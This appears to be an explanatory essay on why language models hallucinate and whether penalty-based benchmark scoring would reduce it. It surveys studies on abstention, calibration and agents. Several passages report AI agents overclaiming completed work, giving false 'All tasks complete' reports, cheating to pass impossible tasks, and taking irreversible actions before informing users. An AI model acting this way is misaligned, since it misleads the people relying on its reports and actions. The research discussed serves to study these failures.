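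Coding agents can also run tests instead of relying on their judgment. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that software agents' reasoning missed their mistakes in 76% of cases, but they still solved 72% of the tasks because failed tests and error messages exposed many errors. A stated threshold might therefore encourage an agent to test its patch more thoroughly before submitting it.

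Coding agents sometimes need to leave the code unchanged. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 SWE-bench tasks in which the bug had already been fixed. The agents changed the code anyway in 35% to 65% of cases. When told to reproduce the bug first and leave the code alone if there was nothing to fix, GPT-5.4 mini correctly made no changes in 88.5% of cases, up from 60.5% without those instructions. When it was told only to reproduce the bug, the rate fell to 47.5%.

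The same instruction made results worse when an earlier patch had not properly fixed the bug. GPT-5.4 mini wrongly left the code alone in 94% of these cases, up from 77%. "Nothing needs fixing" is a claim that can be false, so a benchmark shouldn't score it like "I don't know". It could award a point when the claim is true, deduct the penalty when it is false, and give 0 to an agent that says it can't tell.

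Giving agents a way to stop can also reduce cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) found that letting GPT-5 flag a flawed task for a human cut its rate of passing by breaking the rules from 54% to 9%. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

### What is unfinished work worth?

SWE-bench gives a half-finished patch the same score as a useless one, while *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) awards partial credit on long computer tasks. In 124 runs, agents stopped before their time was up, often because they wrongly thought they had finished. These runs earned an average of 22% to 51% of the available credit, depending on the model.

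Partial credit raises the threshold. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for finished work and 0.4 points for handing over unfinished work and saying what is missing, but loses 3 points for wrongly calling the work finished. By the penalty formula, it should call the work finished only if it is more than (0.4 + 3)/(1 + 3) = 85% sure. A prompt that still gave the threshold as 75% would conflict with the scoring.

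Agents often don't disclose that they left part of a task undone. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files, for example in a security audit. The agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, they claimed to have reviewed everything, and in another 27.5% they didn't mention the unopened files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as those that had opened every file.

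The researchers checked the reports against records of what each agent had opened. A benchmark could use such records to give partial credit for disclosing a gap and apply the full penalty for falsely claiming completeness. It should probably penalize an unmentioned gap too, since most readers would assume the review was complete.

Evidence that agents misreport their work weakens Artificial Analysis's argument that failed coding attempts do little harm because people notice them. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69.3% of the false or misleading claims in agents' reports overstated what the work achieved. In one case, an agent reported "All tasks complete" after two tests passed, although its database code skipped a required step for some tables. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* found that agents faked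 success most often in open-ended, science-style tasks with no automatic check.

An agent can also report a problem honestly but too late. Liu and colleagues describe agents that canceled a flight, found no suitable replacement, and only then told the user. To prevent this, an agent would have to apply the threshold before each action it can't undo. If a job has thirty such actions and each is 95% likely to be right, the chance of completing it without a mistake is again about 21%.

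## Would changing the scoring be enough to reduce hallucination?

Changing the scoring would probably make models guess less on tests, but there is little evidence that it would be enough to reduce hallucination in everyday use. For that to happen, leaderboards that penalize wrong answers would have to change what developers aim for, and developers would have to change how they train models and which versions they release. Those models would then have to guess less when people ask ordinary questions, with no threshold in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues say in OpenAI's post that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations", so the effect depends on what developers do.

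### Errors that begin in pretraining

Some errors arise before anyone grades the model's answers. Kalai and colleagues show this by comparing two tasks, writing valid text and judging whether a text is valid. Any language model can be used for the second task. It gives each possible text a probability, so a simple program can label a text valid if its probability is above a cut-off and invalid otherwise. They consider how often this program would be wrong on an even mix of valid texts and random errors, and prove that

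error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − V/E − δ.

V/E is the ratio of valid responses to wrong ones. It is small for birthdays, where a question has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". The last term, δ, is also small after pretraining, as explained below. A model that can't tell valid statements from invalid ones will therefore produce errors.

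The best-known consequence concerns arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model (one that has only been pretrained) should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved an earlier version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* and stressed that the cause was unrelated to the model's architecture or the quality of its data.

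The share of facts that appear only once in the data is an estimate, based on work by Alan Turing, of how much the data has missed. It doesn't mean that the model forgets whatever it has seen only once. If a fifth of the birthday statements in a large sample are about people who appear only once, about a fifth of new statements from the same source will be about people who aren't in the sample. Any date the model gives for those people has a 1-in-365 chance of being right.

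The exact theorem is a little weaker than the 20% example suggests. With N training examples and a share s of them appearing once, it guarantees, with at least 99% probability, an error rate of at least

s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

for birthdays. With s = 20% and δ = 0, the guaranteed minimum is 7.7% for a million examples and 18.0% for a hundred million. Kalai and colleagues also prove that an efficient method can keep the error rate of a calibrated model to about 20.1% in the second case, so for large datasets the bound is close to the best possible.

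The theorem assumes that each fact is random and unrelated to the others, that there is only one way to write it, and that the training data contain no errors. It also assumes people ask about each fact as often as it appears in the training data. Kalai and colleagues expect errors in the data and multiple phrasings to make hallucination more common. The other assumptions can make the bound too high in real use. For example, a model can often guess someone's nationality from their name, and users may ask mostly about famous people, whose birthdays appear many times in the data.

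### Why abstention can still prevent the false statement

A model can escape the bound if its δ is large. δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the responses it rates above the cut-off and the total probability of those same responses in the training text. Suppose the training text always gives a date and a model always replies "I don't know". That reply has probability 1 under the model and 0 in the training text, so δ is 1. The guaranteed minimum error rate is then below zero, so the bound doesn't exclude any error rate.

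Pretraining keeps δ small because a model with a large δ could fit its training text better by scaling those probabilities up or down. Later training doesn't have to do this. Vempala, one of the four authors, said in a December 2025 talk that later training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

Calibration in this theorem means matching the training text, which is different from reporting confidence accurately. A model could decline to give any birthday it hadn't learned, and so have a large δ, while perfectly estimating its chances of being right.

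A model needs to be uncertain of an answer to abstain from giving it. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. Language models process words in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE" instead of single letters, which makes letters harder to count. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out first, counts reliably. A penalty for wrong answers would have helped DeepSeek-V3 only if it had been uncertain of its count. Such a penalty also would not stop a model from repeating, with full confidence, a misconception it learned from many web pages.

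### Do developers follow the leaderboards?

A 2026 forum post, *Paper close reading*, raises an awkward question for the proposal. If developers train models to maximize benchmark scores, and those benchmarks reward guessing, why do the leading closed models hallucinate less even as their scores keep rising? (The post covers only the 2025 paper's abstract and introduction, and allows that the rest may answer this.)

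Developers can evidently train models to decline to answer questions even while most major benchmarks still use binary grading. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini, which made far fewer errors on SimpleQA than o4-mini, before it proposed any change to the scoring. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already declining many SimpleQA questions in 2024.

This may be because declining to answer lowers a model's score very little on some tests. On SimpleQA, o4-mini's 51 extra answers per hundred questions gained it only two points. On a test with four options per question, 51 blind guesses would gain about 13 points. A developer could therefore train a model to guess on multiple-choice tests and decline obscure questions elsewhere, a possibility that *Paper close reading* also raises. Such a model would do well on leaderboards with binary scoring without hallucinating as much in use.

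Two developers improved in different ways on *AA-Omniscience*, which deducts a point for each wrong answer. The table compares models from November 2025 with their successors in April 2026, before Artificial Analysis changed the questions. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy was at most 56%, since it wasn't among the top three.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Net score |
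| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, November 2025 | 39% | 49% | −10 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 54% | about 40% | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, April 2026 | at most 56% | at most 23% | 33 |

OpenAI's newer model made fewer errors because it answered more questions correctly. It was no more likely to decline the questions it didn't get right, and gave wrong answers to about 86% of them, compared with 81% for GPT-5. Google's newer model got at most slightly more questions right but gave far fewer wrong answers, so it must have declined many more. Both companies faced the same public leaderboards, so the leaderboards alone can't explain the difference.

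Google's change is what we would expect under the proposal if developers respond to penalties. By April, the test made up an eighth of Artificial Analysis's main index, which gave developers a reason to care about it. Google may have had other reasons for the change, such as complaints from customers. But if the test caused it, one test with penalties among many binary ones was enough, and Kalai and colleagues were too pessimistic in expecting such tests to be outweighed by the binary ones.

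The trend has continued. On the revised questions, Artificial Analysis gives Google's Gemini 4 Argon a hallucination rate of 4%, the lowest of any model.

### Rewards that no leaderboard controls

Developers choose their own training rewards, and some of the clearest evidence on guessing concerns those rewards. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer outright. Some lack a necessary detail, such as the dog's weight when someone asks how much of a drug to give a dog. Others rest on a false premise or have no known answer.

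Two models trained to reason step by step abstained 24% less on average than the models they were based on. They abstained less even in math and science, where reasoning training is meant to improve performance. When the researchers raised one model's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy rose but its abstention stayed flat or fell. Model size had almost no effect on abstention.

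The researchers also compared versions of Tülu 3, an open model, from successive stages of training. Abstention mostly rose as the model learned from example answers and then from comparisons between better and worse answers, but fell once it trained on right-or-wrong rewards. On questions with missing details, however, abstention had already dropped sharply in the first stage, possibly because the examples included few such questions.

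This supports the view that models learn to guess when guessing is rewarded. But a developer can change a training reward without waiting for a leaderboard to change, as researchers did in the penalty experiments described earlier. Reasoning models can also remain cautious, as gpt-5-thinking-mini does.

Human ratings are another possible cause of hallucination. Developers often train models on people's judgments of which answer is better, and a rater who doesn't check the facts may prefer a confident falsehood to "I don't know". *Paper close reading* points out that this could teach a model to give false answers even when it has information showing they are false, whereas the 2025 paper focuses on guesses made under uncertainty.

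In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) looked for this effect in references that models invent. The main analysis compared answers to 900 questions about law, science and medicine from 12 open models at different stages of training. Training after the base stage raised the rate of fabricated citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Naboulsi also trained a scoring program on surface features of citations, without telling it whether the cited works existed. The program scored the output of the later-stage models higher 86% of the time, mainly because it contained more citations. A hurried rater might also favor answers with more citations without checking that the works exist.

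The experiment doesn't prove that such preferences cause fabrication. Naboulsi predicted that fabrication would rise most where the temptation to fabricate was greatest, but it didn't. Later training also makes models better at following instructions, so they may invent references simply because the prompt asks for some. Naboulsi notes that only an experiment that changes the reward during training could settle whether the preferences are the cause.

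If raters are a major cause of hallucination, penalizing wrong answers on leaderboards would not remove that cause. Developers would also have to get raters to check answers, and they would have to accept that users may dislike a model that often declines to answer.

### Do models know enough about their own errors?

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives what may be the most serious rival explanation, which is that models can't separate their right answers from their wrong ones well enough, whatever the incentives. It also argues that most progress on factual questions has come from models learning more facts. GPT-5.5 fits that description, but Gemini 3.1 Pro doesn't.

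In the studies reviewed, the AUROC for factual questions was usually between 0.70 and 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a simulation, a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 got 75% of questions right. To cut its error rate from 25% to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28%, and the loss becomes negligible only at 0.95 or above.

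Out of 100 questions, the simulated model goes from 75 right answers to 36. A 3-point penalty for each wrong answer would still favor the cautious version, which scores at least 36 − 5 × 3 = 21, while answering everything scores 75 − 25 × 3 = 0. So a penalty can give a developer a reason to accept this trade even when the model's confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right, but it can't make the trade any better for a user who loses about half the right answers.

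Declining to answer gives a much better trade between right answers lost and wrong answers avoided when the model knows little. Suppose gpt-5-thinking-mini would have matched o4-mini's 24 right and 75 wrong answers on SimpleQA if it had answered nearly everything. By declining about half the questions, it gave up 2 right answers and avoided 49 wrong ones. An AUROC of about 0.79 is enough to do this, and that is well within the range Yona and colleagues found. If the assumption is roughly right, o4-mini's high error rate was due more to how rarely it declined than to a poor ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

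Other evidence suggests that models sometimes fail to use what they know. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models recognize internally when a problem can't be solved, yet don't say so. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning and then gave a definite answer anyway. Better incentives could plausibly help in these cases.

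But noticing that a problem lacks a number may be easier than noticing that a remembered date is false. Yona and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained models to confess to deliberate violations of safety rules. The models didn't learn to confess to hallucinations as well, which Yona and colleagues take as a sign that a model can't report an error it has no internal trace of. They prefer that models give doubtful answers with an honest hedge. If a model is right on 60% of a group of answers, hedging all of them keeps the correct answers, which abstaining would lose.

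### Is hallucination built into the architecture?

*Incentives or Ontology?* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) rejects the incentive explanation altogether. The paper argues that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, only continues patterns in text. It has no representation of what it knows, so it can't determine when to abstain, and "I don't know" is another pattern it has learned to produce. On this view, incentives change how often a model guesses but don't remove the cause of hallucination, and only a separate system that checks claims can eliminate it.

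The experiments in earlier sections contradict the strong form of this argument. After training with a 1-point penalty, Llama-3.1-8B declined more factual questions and was right more often when it answered, so its abstentions can't have been unrelated to which questions it could answer correctly. It matters little whether "I don't know" is a learned pattern if the model produces it mostly where its answer would have been wrong.

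Ackermann and Emanuilov's main evidence is their Licensing Oracle, an outside program that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and blocks those that fail. They report that it prevented every false answer. This shows that outside checking works where someone has already collected the facts, but not that changing the rewards would fail. The two sides also disagree less than the paper's title suggests, because Kalai and colleagues agree that base models will make errors, which they say come from fitting models to text, whatever the architecture.

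Kalai and colleagues don't seem to have answered this paper directly. OpenAI had already responded in its post to the general claim that hallucinations are inevitable, saying that models can abstain when uncertain. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) takes a middle position, that basic limits and flawed data guarantee some hallucination and binary scoring adds to it. This explanation fits the evidence better than one based on either cause alone.

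### Does restraint carry over to ordinary questions?

The least tested step is whether a change in scoring would reduce hallucination in ordinary use. People rarely state a threshold when they ask a chatbot something, and models' willingness to abstain depends heavily on the prompt. *Paper close reading* describes a small test of this, using the question about Adam Kalai's birthday. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 both abstained. DeepSeek's chat model invented a date three times in a row, even though the prompt asked for one only if it knew, but it abstained when the prompt explicitly offered the option of admitting ignorance. This is only one question, but larger experiments also found that abstention depends on the prompt. Kirichenko and colleagues raised abstention with a system prompt that described when not to answer, and the search agent Search-R1 hardly ever abstained until its prompt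 allowed it.

Good results on AA-Omniscience may therefore overstate how careful a model is in ordinary use. One of its questions, which *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces with the full prompt, asks in what year the philosopher Paul Redding introduced the phrase "the myth of the endogenously given". A student asking this wouldn't include the prompt's warning against wrong answers. Testers could measure the difference by running the same models with and without the warning.

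Stated thresholds could make this problem worse. The proposal tells a model to make its best guess when the threshold is 0, and a model might treat a prompt with no threshold the same way. It could then follow every stated threshold perfectly and still guess at every question without one. A model that had only learned to be cautious in general would do worse on the benchmark but might hallucinate less in normal conversation. Some failed attempts to teach thresholds produced such models, which declined to answer far more often than before, regardless of the stated threshold.

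Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of a model, one with stated penalties and one with right-or-wrong rewards, and comparing their errors in conversations that don't mention scoring. No one appears to have published such an experiment. Benchmarks could also include some questions without a stated threshold and count the wrong answers, but to turn those counts into a score, test makers would again have to choose a penalty that the model can't see.
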